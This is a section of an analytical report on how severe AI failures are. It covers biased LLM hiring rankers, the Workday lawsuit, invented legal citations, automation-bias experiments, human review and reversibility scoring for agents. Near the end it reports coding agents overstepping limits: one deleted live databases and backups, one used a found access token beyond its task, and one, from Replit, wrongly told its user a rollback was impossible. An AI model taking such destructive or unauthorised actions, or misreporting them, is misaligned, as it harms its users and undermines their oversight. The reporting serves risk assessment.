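The wording of the job advertisement can also affect candidates' scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open models and reports that assertive, "agentic" wording lowered women's scores, with an effect size of 0.309 (the maximum is 1). Coded exclusionary wording lowered the scores of non-White candidates much more, with effect sizes from 0.646 to 0.758. However, the main cause was an explicit label giving the candidate's demographic group, which an ordinary CV wouldn't contain.

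### Mobley v. Workday

The main American court case about automated screening shows how hard it is to prove that a ranker harmed someone. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, 2026, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*). In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

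The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. The plaintiffs want nationwide classes for alleged discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday says these classes could include millions of people. On 10 November 2026 the company opposed them and asked the court to break up the existing age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

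Workday argues that employers make the hiring decisions and that each customer chooses which features to switch on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 applicants. The applicants' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This supports Workday's case, but a biased ranker could produce the same pattern, because applicants see only the outcome and most are rejected either way.

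Access to company records hasn't settled the matter. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. An applicant without a lawyer would have even less evidence.

### Invented citations in court

False legal citations are probably the best-documented failures of text generation. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. He leaves out mere allegations but includes some decisions where the use of AI was unconfirmed.

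*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. The quarterly number of cases fell during the year from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and says there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

Delays in recording cases may explain part of the fall. The total was 2,184 on 12 October, according to Vaquill, a company that wrote about the database for risk managers. The total therefore grew by 150 in six weeks. At least 33 of those additions must belong to earlier quarters, because the fourth quarter had only 117 cases. The counts also aren't adjusted for how much lawyers used AI. If they used it more during 2026, the error rate fell faster than the number of cases.

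Penalties vary a good deal:

- A New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended a case and ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the false citations, as reported in Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.
- A federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.
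- Another lawyer had to pay $2,500 personally for invented quotations from real cases. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, notes that this lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee.

Those invented quotations are harder to catch than a fake case. Anyone who looks up a fake case will find nothing, but when a real case is falsely described, the reader has to open the decision to discover the problem. When the court pointed out the quotations, the lawyer removed the quotation marks and left the inaccurate account in place. Masnick, writing on the website Techdirt, describes another failed correction, in which lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, submitted a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

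Errors in court filings are also unusually likely to be caught. The opposing side has the skill and the incentive to check every citation, and a judge can punish mistakes. Few people check a hospital letter or a product description so closely. Even for court filings, the database includes only the errors that somebody caught, so it can't be used to estimate what share went unnoticed.

### Comparing the failures

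| | Ranking | Generating |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Low, because neither the rejected person nor the employer sees the comparison | Higher, because the error is in the output, but somebody must check it |
| People affected | Potentially everyone the system scores | Often one reader, but millions if the text or image spreads |
| Ability to contest | Weak without access to scores and other candidates' results | Stronger, because the reader can point to the false statement |
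| Typical severity | A small lost chance, which may recur | A correction, a delay or wasted work |
| Worst case | Long exclusion from work, or fatal delay in an emergency department | Fatal medical advice, or large-scale fraud in the case of misuse |

The severity entries are judgements based on the mechanisms, because the audits measure scores and selections rather than what happened to people afterwards. The court cases record real penalties, but only for errors that came to light. Comparing a simulated shortlist with a $39,000 court order is therefore not a fair basis for concluding that generating is worse.

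The cut-off example gives some idea of the typical harm from ranking. Before the deduction, 5% of each group reached the recruiter. After it, 4% of the affected group did. If each member of that group applies for 100 similar jobs, and every employer's system makes the same deduction, they reach a recruiter four times on average instead of five. At a 2% chance of being hired each time, their expected number of job offers falls from 0.10 to 0.08. If scores barely change between employers, this is a shared failure, and the loss falls mostly on the same few people.

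A wrong ranking also benefits someone, because another applicant gets the interview. The total number of interviews stays the same, so an assessor who looked only at totals would find no harm. A false statement in a letter usually has no such offsetting benefit.

Contesting a decision requires evidence that it was wrong. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, noted that few laws required audits of hiring systems and argued that more transparency would help applicants act against discrimination. A written explanation may be less useful than it sounds, because Roy and colleagues found that models' stated reasons often diverged from their decisions. Human review doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, because people tend to follow biased recommendations, and a recruiter who reads only the top 50 applications won't see anyone wrongly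 ranked below them.

The severity of a failure still depends heavily on the field. In a hospital, a system that ranks patients for triage can delay treatment for a heart attack, and one that drafts letters can state the wrong dose of a blood thinner. Either mistake can kill. In recruitment, a lost interview is usually worse than a clumsy letter, though a letter that mistakenly withdraws a job offer could be worse still. Ranking failures are harder to see and contest in both fields, so they can do damage for longer. That is a reason to expect more severe harm from some of them, but it doesn't show that ranking failures are worse than generating failures on average.

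### When one model does both

A single language model can now score a CV, sort a list and write the rejection letter, but the distinction between ranking and generating still matters because the model's bias can differ between tasks. Keita and colleagues had the same models estimate salaries, suggest ten jobs for each candidate and write a short recommendation. The salary estimates consistently favoured men, but the job lists gave men only slightly more managerial roles. The recommendations described women with more words for warmth and fewer for assertiveness, mostly because they echoed wording already in the résumés. An auditor who tested only one of these outputs could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

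The objection shows that the label applies to a use rather than to a model. Even "ranking" may be too broad a category. Roy and colleagues gave models the same hiring task in six formats, including pass or fail, numerical scores and comparisons between candidates. Scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgements did, and the order in which candidates were presented affected the comparisons. An assessor would therefore need to know which format the employer used.

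A general-purpose model is harder to label as a ranking or generating tool because its developer cannot know what every customer will do with it. A recruiter can move from drafting to ranking within one conversation by asking which applicant looks strongest. That change can have legal consequences, since the European Commission does not regard scoring people as a minor task.

Generated text can also feed into a ranking even when no one asks for scores. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined summaries of résumés that differed only in the name, and linked differences in how the summaries framed candidates to disagreements in later hiring judgements. If a recruiter reads 1,000 summaries and opens the 50 most promising résumés, the summariser is part of a ranking system. Each summary can be inspected, but an applicant with a lukewarm one will probably never see it.

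## Whether the system informs, recommends or decides

A recruiter who opens only the CVs at the top of a ranked list is formally in charge of hiring, but the ranking has already determined the outcome for everyone further down. The system can therefore have much more influence than the recruiter's job description suggests.

### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The hospital's triage system could take over any of them.

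| Stage | What the triage system does | What the nurse still does |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collects pulse, temperature and symptoms, and flags abnormal readings | Works out what the readings mean, chooses the next patient and calls them |
| Analysing information | Combines the readings into an estimate of each patient's risk | Chooses the next patient and calls them |
| Selecting a decision | Recommends which patient to see next | Accepts or changes the recommendation and calls the patient |
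| Carrying out the decision | Calls the patient to a treatment room | Watches and steps in if necessary |

The hospital can automate each stage to a different level. At the decision stage, the levels range from listing options to acting without approval, much like the OECD's four levels of autonomy.

The line between analysis and selection can blur in practice. A list of patients sorted by risk is formally only analysis, but a busy nurse who works down from the top is treating it as a recommendation. Even the earliest stage can determine a decision, because a nurse can't take account of a symptom the system failed to collect.

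The stage therefore shows where a system enters a decision, not how much it changes the result. To measure that, an assessor can give people the same cases with opposite recommendations. For a choice between A and B,

influence = P(choose A | system recommends A) − P(choose A | system recommends B)

The measured influence is 0 if people ignore the system and 1 if they always follow it. The rate of agreement would overstate this influence, because a nurse who agrees with the system might have picked the same patient anyway.

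### When the automation breaks down

The main evidence on the stages comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by the psychologist Linda Onnasch. It tested the prediction that more automation helps people while it works and leaves them worse off when it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, calls this the lumberjack effect, because a higher tree falls harder.

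Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task, in fields such as aviation and process control. A higher degree meant automating later stages or automating a stage more fully. Sixteen experiments measured performance while the automation worked, and nine measured how well people did the task by hand after the automation failed completely. Others measured workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on). Because the experiments used different scales, the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated a rank correlation (Kendall's tau), which runs from −1 to 1.

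More automation correlated with better performance while the system worked (0.51), worse performance after a breakdown (−0.34) and lower situation awareness (−0.29). The pattern was strongest in six experiments that compared automation of analysis with automation that also chose actions, where the correlations were 0.68 while the system worked and −0.90 after a breakdown. A likely explanation is that people who choose the actions themselves stay familiar with the situation, so they are better prepared to take over.

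The −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The results for individual experiments suggest that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. The researchers also singled out this group after the main analysis. Because they used ranks, the correlations show how consistently performance fell but not by how much.

Even so, this is close to a direct test of whether a task property improves a prediction when the sector is already known. Each experiment kept the field the same and changed only the automation, so differences between fields can't explain the result. The result concerns what happened after a failure, so it is closer to a measure of severity than of likelihood.

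The study didn't examine whether the sector adds anything once the task is known. It measured performance, not harm, and the same slow response could be trivial in one field and fatal in another. Most of the participants were students doing laboratory tasks with automation that is now more than a decade old.

Results from more realistic settings are less clear. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator and found no such trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulated fault was in a plant valve, so the automation supporting the operators still worked. They added that the study had few crews and that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. But they accepted that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings and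 called its relevance there an open question. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, studied another complex control setting and found that performance varied least from person to person at the highest level of automation.

### When the advice is wrong

A complete breakdown is easy to notice, unlike a fluent but wrong answer from a language model. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it.

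*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate its output. Half saw the model's ordinary recommendations, while the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The group shown errors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning after statistical adjustment, and their first-choice diagnoses were correct 18 percentage points less often.

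Those figures are averages over all six cases, so if the errors did not affect the three cases with sound advice, the drop in the other three was about twice as large. Consulting the model was also optional, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

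Two experiments found much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases, and the AI improved performance overall. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of their answers, compared with 3.9% for West Point cadets. These figures don't contradict the mammogram study, because the experiments measured different things. The pathology figure counts only errors that were unlikely without the AI, whereas some of the radiologists' ratings would have been wrong anyway.

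### Two experiments on hiring

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, examined people who review biased hiring recommendations. It analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online. For each decision, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that included him, so every remaining decision selected two candidates from one group and one from the other.

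The simulated AI recommendations were neutral, moderately biased at rates taken from real models, or severely biased, with both recommended candidates from one group. The table shows the results for high-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | Rate at which the AI favoured White candidates | Rate at which people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
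| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

People reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly. Under severe bias, the influence was 0.81 (0.90 − 0.09). Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor quality were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for high-paid jobs when the recommendations were severely biased against those candidates.

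The design probably overstates how much recommendations influence real recruiters. Participants had about a minute for each qualified candidate, and because the four were equally good, they could use the recommendation to break the tie without seeming to choose a worse candidate.

A European Commission study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, found much less influence. Its participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who chose between pairs of job or loan applicants. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. Some had no AI, while others had either a "generic" model that took gender and nationality into account or a "fair" model that left them out.

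Even when the AI's grades clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. If they followed the grades equally often when the other applicant was favoured, the AI's influence was only about 0.10, the difference between 55% and 45%. That was still enough to turn a preference for women among participants without AI into a preference for men among those with the generic model.

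Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and most would have earned more by always following whichever model they had, so the low influence was not a sign of careful review. A single figure for influence can't show whether people are reviewing well, which means accepting sound advice and rejecting bad advice.

### What a human in charge changes

Review can reduce the average severity of failures by catching some before they do harm. Let c be the share of the system's errors that a reviewer corrects, and h the average harm from an error that nobody corrects. If corrections come in time to prevent all the harm, then

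average severity = (1 − c) × h

When a system acts alone, c is 0. If a reviewer accepts 90% of its errors, c is 0.1, and average severity is only a tenth lower than with no reviewer. How people work with the system determines c, while h depends largely on the field. A reviewer who catches half the errors halves the average harm in both a shop and an emergency department, but the remaining harm is far greater in the emergency department.

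*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an example in which automated heart readings wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. The clinicians therefore caught about three quarters of these errors, so c was about 0.75.

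A system can strongly influence decisions even when a human is formally in charge. In the Washington experiment, people made every final choice, but when the AI was severely biased, they made nearly the same choices as it did. A classification form with a box for "human makes the final decision" would put that arrangement in the same class as a tool that everybody ignores. The box would also do little to distinguish between employers. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that used AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

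Asking reviewers how much a system influences them is not a reliable substitute for measuring that influence. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, most participants insisted that the decision remained theirs, but three described cases in which the model's output risked strongly swaying them. This problem matters for legal tests such as "material influence" in the EU AI Act and "principal basis" in US federal policy, and for the autonomy fields in incident databases.

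High influence isn't harmful in itself. Suppose a reviewer is right 75% of the time alone, 85% of the time with correct advice and 50% of the time with wrong advice. If a share e of the recommendations is wrong, the reviewer's overall accuracy is

0.85 × (1 − e) + 0.50 × e

The reviewer's accuracy with the system is above 75% as long as the system's error rate, e, is below about 29%. A system that is wrong 5% of the time would raise accuracy to about 83%, although the reviewer would do much worse than without it in the cases where the system was wrong.

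Systems that only inform may leave people freer to make their own decisions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot used before consultations with specialists. The notes of doctors who had its help showed no detectable difference in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is consistent with a distinction between analysing information and choosing actions, but the trial didn't compare the chatbot with a version that made stronger recommendations.

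### When review works

Defenders of human oversight can fairly reply that many of these experiments tested review under poor conditions. Participants often had little time, no feedback on earlier decisions and no guidance about when to disagree with the system. Better arrangements help, although none works in every setting.

One way to reduce automation bias is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence that such "cognitive forcing" works more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. However, three versions of it failed in an experiment where 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Users may also resist it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

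Explanations seem to reduce over-reliance mainly when they make checking easier. In five studies with 731 participants, also summarised in *AI Watchdog*, they did so only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. An interface with a one-click "accept" button and a long form for disagreement would therefore tend to increase the system's influence.

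Warnings about particular cases also look promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

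Three other language models gave the ratings. The researchers had inserted the errors by hand, so these models had no particular reason to make the same ones. Real errors are harder to catch this way because language models often agree on a wrong answer, as Kim and colleagues found.

Telling reviewers about automation bias is probably not enough to prevent it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* explains that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable reviewers to be aware of the bias. But the physicians in the 2025 trial had trained in evaluating AI output and still did worse when given wrong advice. Training can also make people more sceptical without making them better at judging advice. The West Point cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did, but they were no more likely to follow good advice.

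The professionals in the European study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Reviewers also need enough time. Reviewing 1,000 CVs at one minute each takes nearly 17 hours. Without enough time, mandatory checking can "become ceremonial", as *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) puts it.

An organisation can test its review process by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many the reviewers correct. The errors should be rare, unlike those in the physician trials, where half the recommendations in the affected groups were wrong. People tend to monitor a system less closely when it has been reliable for a long time, so a reviewer who catches most errors in a short test may catch far fewer after months in which the system was nearly always right.

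## Reversibility of the system's actions and of the harm

Someone may be able to repair an error that nobody caught beforehand. A recruiter who learns that the ranking program misread a CV can invite the applicant to an interview if the job is still open. How much harm remains depends on whether someone can undo the action, whether they can undo its consequences, and whether they notice the error in time.

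### Actions, consequences and timing

Undoing an action doesn't always undo the harm. Suppose a welfare office's system wrongly refuses a claim worth £90 a week. A clerk can reverse the refusal in minutes, and if the office finds the mistake after 20 weeks, it can pay the missing £1,800. But if the claimant lost their flat in the fifteenth week, the payment won't return it to them.

In other cases the action cannot be reversed, but the victim can be compensated. An agent that pays the wrong supplier may be unable to recover the money, but its owner can still pay the right one. That supplier is then no worse off, but the total loss is the same because the owner bears it instead.

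Both remedies usually have a deadline. Suppose a hosting company keeps deleted data for 48 hours. If the time people take to notice an error follows an exponential distribution with mean m, the chance that they notice within a window of length w is

1 − e^(−w/m)

If users take an average of one day to notice an error, they notice it in time to reverse it in 86% of cases. If they take an average of ten days, they do so in only 18%. Users of a booking system will spot a missing database within minutes but may not notice for weeks that an agent has slightly corrupted a price column, so the subtler error could be harder to reverse.

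### Expected loss from one deletion

A simple formula separates the chance of a failure from what it costs:

expected loss = chance of failure × size of loss × share not recovered

Suppose an agent maintains a small firm's booking database and has a 1% chance of deleting it each year. If the data could not be recovered, the firm would lose £200,000 in records, missed bookings and staff time. With a nightly backup, it would lose only the latest bookings and a few hours of work, together worth £6,000.

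| Backups | Share not recovered | Loss if the deletion happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | £200,000 | £2,000 |
| Nightly, always work | 3% | £6,000 | £60 |
| Nightly, fail one time in ten | 12.7% | £25,400 | £254 |

In the last row, £200 of the £254 comes from cases where the backup fails. Hourly backups could save at most the other £54, so this firm should test its backups before making them more frequent.

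In this example, backups don't change the chance of a deletion. In practice, a firm that trusts its backups might supervise the agent less closely, which could make deletions more likely. But with reliable backups, the chance of a deletion would have to rise from 1% to 33% before the firm was as badly off as it was without them.

The severity of the failure is the product of the last two terms of the formula. Reversibility is therefore part of severity, which complicates any claim that reversibility predicts it.

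### An insurance score for agents

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives every action an irreversibility value from 0 to 1. These are some of its default values:

| Action | Irreversibility |
|---|---|
| Read or search | 0.00 |
| Write to a file under version control | 0.10 |
| Insert into a database with rollback | 0.20 |
| Write to an unversioned file | 0.60 |
| Delete with a way to restore | 0.70 |
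| Send an email or other external message | 0.80 |
| Commit a financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Delete permanently | 1.00 |

The scheme multiplies an action's irreversibility rating by a weighted sum of four other ratings: how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent is, when the action comes in the job, and how clearly the logs tie a loss to the agent. An action with an irreversibility of 0 therefore scores 0 whatever its other ratings are.

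In one worked example, an agent fixes date-handling code and then runs a migration, a bulk change to a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions are reads, searches or tests, which score 0. The code edit scores 0.081, and the migration, with an irreversibility of 0.90, scores 0.621. The scheme combines the average score with a measure of the riskiest actions to get 0.290, which a standard S-shaped curve converts into a 22.1% chance of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

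This figure is sensitive to modelling choices. The example measures the riskiest actions using the migration alone, whereas the paper's general formula averages the riskiest fifth, here two actions. Averaging both would reduce the chance of loss to about 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800.

The researchers set the irreversibility values by judgement, and they advise users to change them where backups or approval steps make an action easier to reverse. They based the dollar amounts on scenarios and public incidents, because there is not yet a body of settled insurance claims for AI agents. A review of 300 real coding runs left 295 of the suggested labels unchanged, which supports the labelling rules, but the researchers say it doesn't validate the size of the losses.

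They also tested how much irreversibility contributes to the score. When they removed it, the rank correlation between the predicted and true chance of failure fell from 0.948 to 0.751, a larger drop than for any other rating. But the test used simulated data, and the simulator had generated each action's irreversibility from the true chance of failure plus random noise. The correlation also concerns only how likely a failure is, so it isn't evidence about severity.

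On 5,000 real coding runs, the score separated dangerous runs from safe ones only modestly. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen dangerous run above a randomly chosen safe one, was 0.637, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A basic statistical model based only on which tools the agent used reached 0.658. The researchers prefer their own score because a customer or claims adjuster can inspect the reasons behind it.

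### A multiplier for drug development

Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a different formula for deciding how thoroughly a drug company should check an AI agent:

risk = base score × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

The base score runs from 1 for retrieving information to 10 for a system that changes its own decision rules. Reversibility and transparency each multiply it by 1, 1.25 or 1.5, with higher multipliers for actions that are harder to reverse or explain. Patient impact multiplies it by 1, 1.25, 1.5 or 3. A final score below 5 is low risk, 5 or more is moderate, 10 or more is high, 20 or more is very high, and above 35 is critical.

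| Use | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing disease and treatment data | 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 | 10.0, high |
| Choosing trial sites | 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 | 6.9, moderate |
| Rescuing slow recruitment | 6 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 | 11.7, high |
| Comparing trial designs | 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 | 30.4, very high |

Trial design gets the highest reversibility factor because decisions become harder to reverse as the trial protocol develops. If the factor were 1, the total would be 20.3, which is still very high. In the recruitment example, the same change would lower the total to 9.4 and the category to moderate.

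Burugupalli and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and say they did not derive them empirically. They did not compare the scores with any record of harm. Their sensitivity check used two other sets of multipliers. When they moved the multipliers closer together, three of the four uses dropped a category, all except site selection.

The reversibility factor also covers how easily people can detect, correct or undo an output, so it combines how soon an error is noticed with whether it can be repaired. A hard-to-detect error in a file with perfect backups could get the same factor as an obvious error in a file with no backups, although the two call for different precautions.

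The two schemes can rate the same system very differently. The agent that analyses disease data has read-only access to the source data, so the insurance scheme would score those actions at 0. VITAL rates the agent as high risk because it plans its own work and its conclusions could influence which treatments a company develops. The ratings differ because the insurance scheme focuses on what the agent changes directly, while VITAL also counts what people may do with its output.

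### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents using the company's models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, appeared to apply to 80% of calls.

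A small share of irreversible calls can still affect many jobs. If an agent makes 100 calls during a job and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible call is 55%. The true figure is probably lower, because irreversible calls are likely to cluster in certain jobs, such as sending reminders. Anthropic could not measure it directly because it could not reliably link calls into jobs.

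The sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and a long coding job with many small edits counts for more than a short job that ends in a payment. Since programmers can often restore earlier versions of their files, the share of irreversible calls could rise as agents spread to other work. Claude, the company's own model, classified the calls, and it could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

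Most irreversible actions are presumably harmless, such as sending a correct email to the right customer, but some actions that look reversible can do lasting damage. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records was among the riskier groups of calls in the study, with an average risk of 4.4 out of 10. The insurance scheme gives reading an irreversibility score of 0, although a diagnosis disclosed to a stranger cannot be made private again.

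Reversibility also affects which kind of supervision works. New users of Claude Code, a coding agent, let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting an agent is sensible when a bad edit can be undone, but it offers little protection against an irreversible action that takes a few seconds.

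### Deleted databases

In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The database belonged to a project run by Jason Lemkin, a software investor, and held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data, which would have been lost permanently if he had believed the agent. Prisma, which makes database tools, mentions the case alongside an agent that dropped 87 tables and another that deleted a database together with its snapshots.

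In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted live data belonging to PocketOS, which sells software to car rental companies. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, said the agent was working on a routine task in a test environment, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). The agent ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, which contained the live data. The deletion took about nine seconds and also removed the backups attached to the volume.

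In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the explanation of the incident from Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer that allowed it to change anything in the user's Railway account. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but a deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately.

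The last backup available to PocketOS was three months old, according to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*. TechRound reported that rental staff couldn't match arriving customers with their bookings. But Railway also kept offsite copies for disasters such as a data centre failure, and it restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane. The disruption lasted 30 hours, so most of that time was evidently not spent restoring the data.

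The case shows why records of severity need updating. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" among the effects. According to the entry in the AI Incident Database, Railway helped to recover data. A researcher who relied on the OECD entry would rate the incident as more severe than one who relied on the AI Incident Database.

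Two threads on Railway's support forum describe similar deletions without mentioning an AI agent. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer called antjanlaban reported making the same kind of deletion request 11 days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and the thread closed with no record of a recovery.

In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the other customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the same help PocketOS had received. This time a command inside the database had destroyed the data but left the volume intact. The reply was that Railway could not reverse individual database commands unless the customer had set up backups. The customer had kept a copy of the damaged database's files and was trying to reconstruct the data from its logs.

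All three customers lost live business data at the same hosting company. The data they could recover, or were told they could recover, depended on which layer of the system the command had reached and on copies they may not have known about. An assessor who followed Railway's documentation before the PocketOS incident would have given the agent's request the maximum irreversibility score of 1.00, but the data was later recovered.

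In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work on a finished season. Such a deletion is reversible in principle, but only by repeating those months of work.

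### Whether reversibility predicts severity

Regulators already use reversibility to assess risk, as in Article 7 of the EU AI Act, Canada's impact levels and Singapore's framework for agents. This is reasonable, but the claim that reversibility predicts severity is partly true by definition, because most severity scales rate a permanent injury as worse than the same injury lasting a week.

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025), a method for testing language models for bias, gives medicine, law, recruitment and mental health a weight of 3 because biased outputs there can cause irreversible harm. Education, recommendation and translation get a weight of 2, partly because the consequences are usually more reversible. Because reversibility helped determine these weights, they can't be used to test it, and the same is true of the severity ratings in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*. *HALF*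 also assigns the weights by sector, so its sector labels are partly estimates of reversibility. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that the categories involve subjective judgement, and note that medical translation would belong in the severe group.

In a fairer test, raters would use the system's settings to judge in advance whether somebody could undo each action. Six months after each failure, different people who hadn't seen those ratings would measure what the victims had lost. Neither the insurance scheme nor VITAL has been tested this way.

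Even a good rating of reversibility would not measure the initial size of the loss. An agent that sends a customer an email with a misspelt name cannot undo it, but the mistake does almost no harm. The firm in the earlier example still loses £6,000 when an agent deletes its database, even though working backups make the deletion mostly reversible. Reversibility should predict severity best among failures that start out about equally large.

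The initial size of the harm depends heavily on the setting. The insurance scheme assumes that a customer who uses agents only to look things up has $2,000 of assets at stake on average, compared with $250,000 for one that uses them in financial operations. In VITAL, the setting can override the calculated score. A simple retrieval tool used in direct patient care could score as little as 1 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 3, which would be low risk, but a special rule raises its rating to very high.

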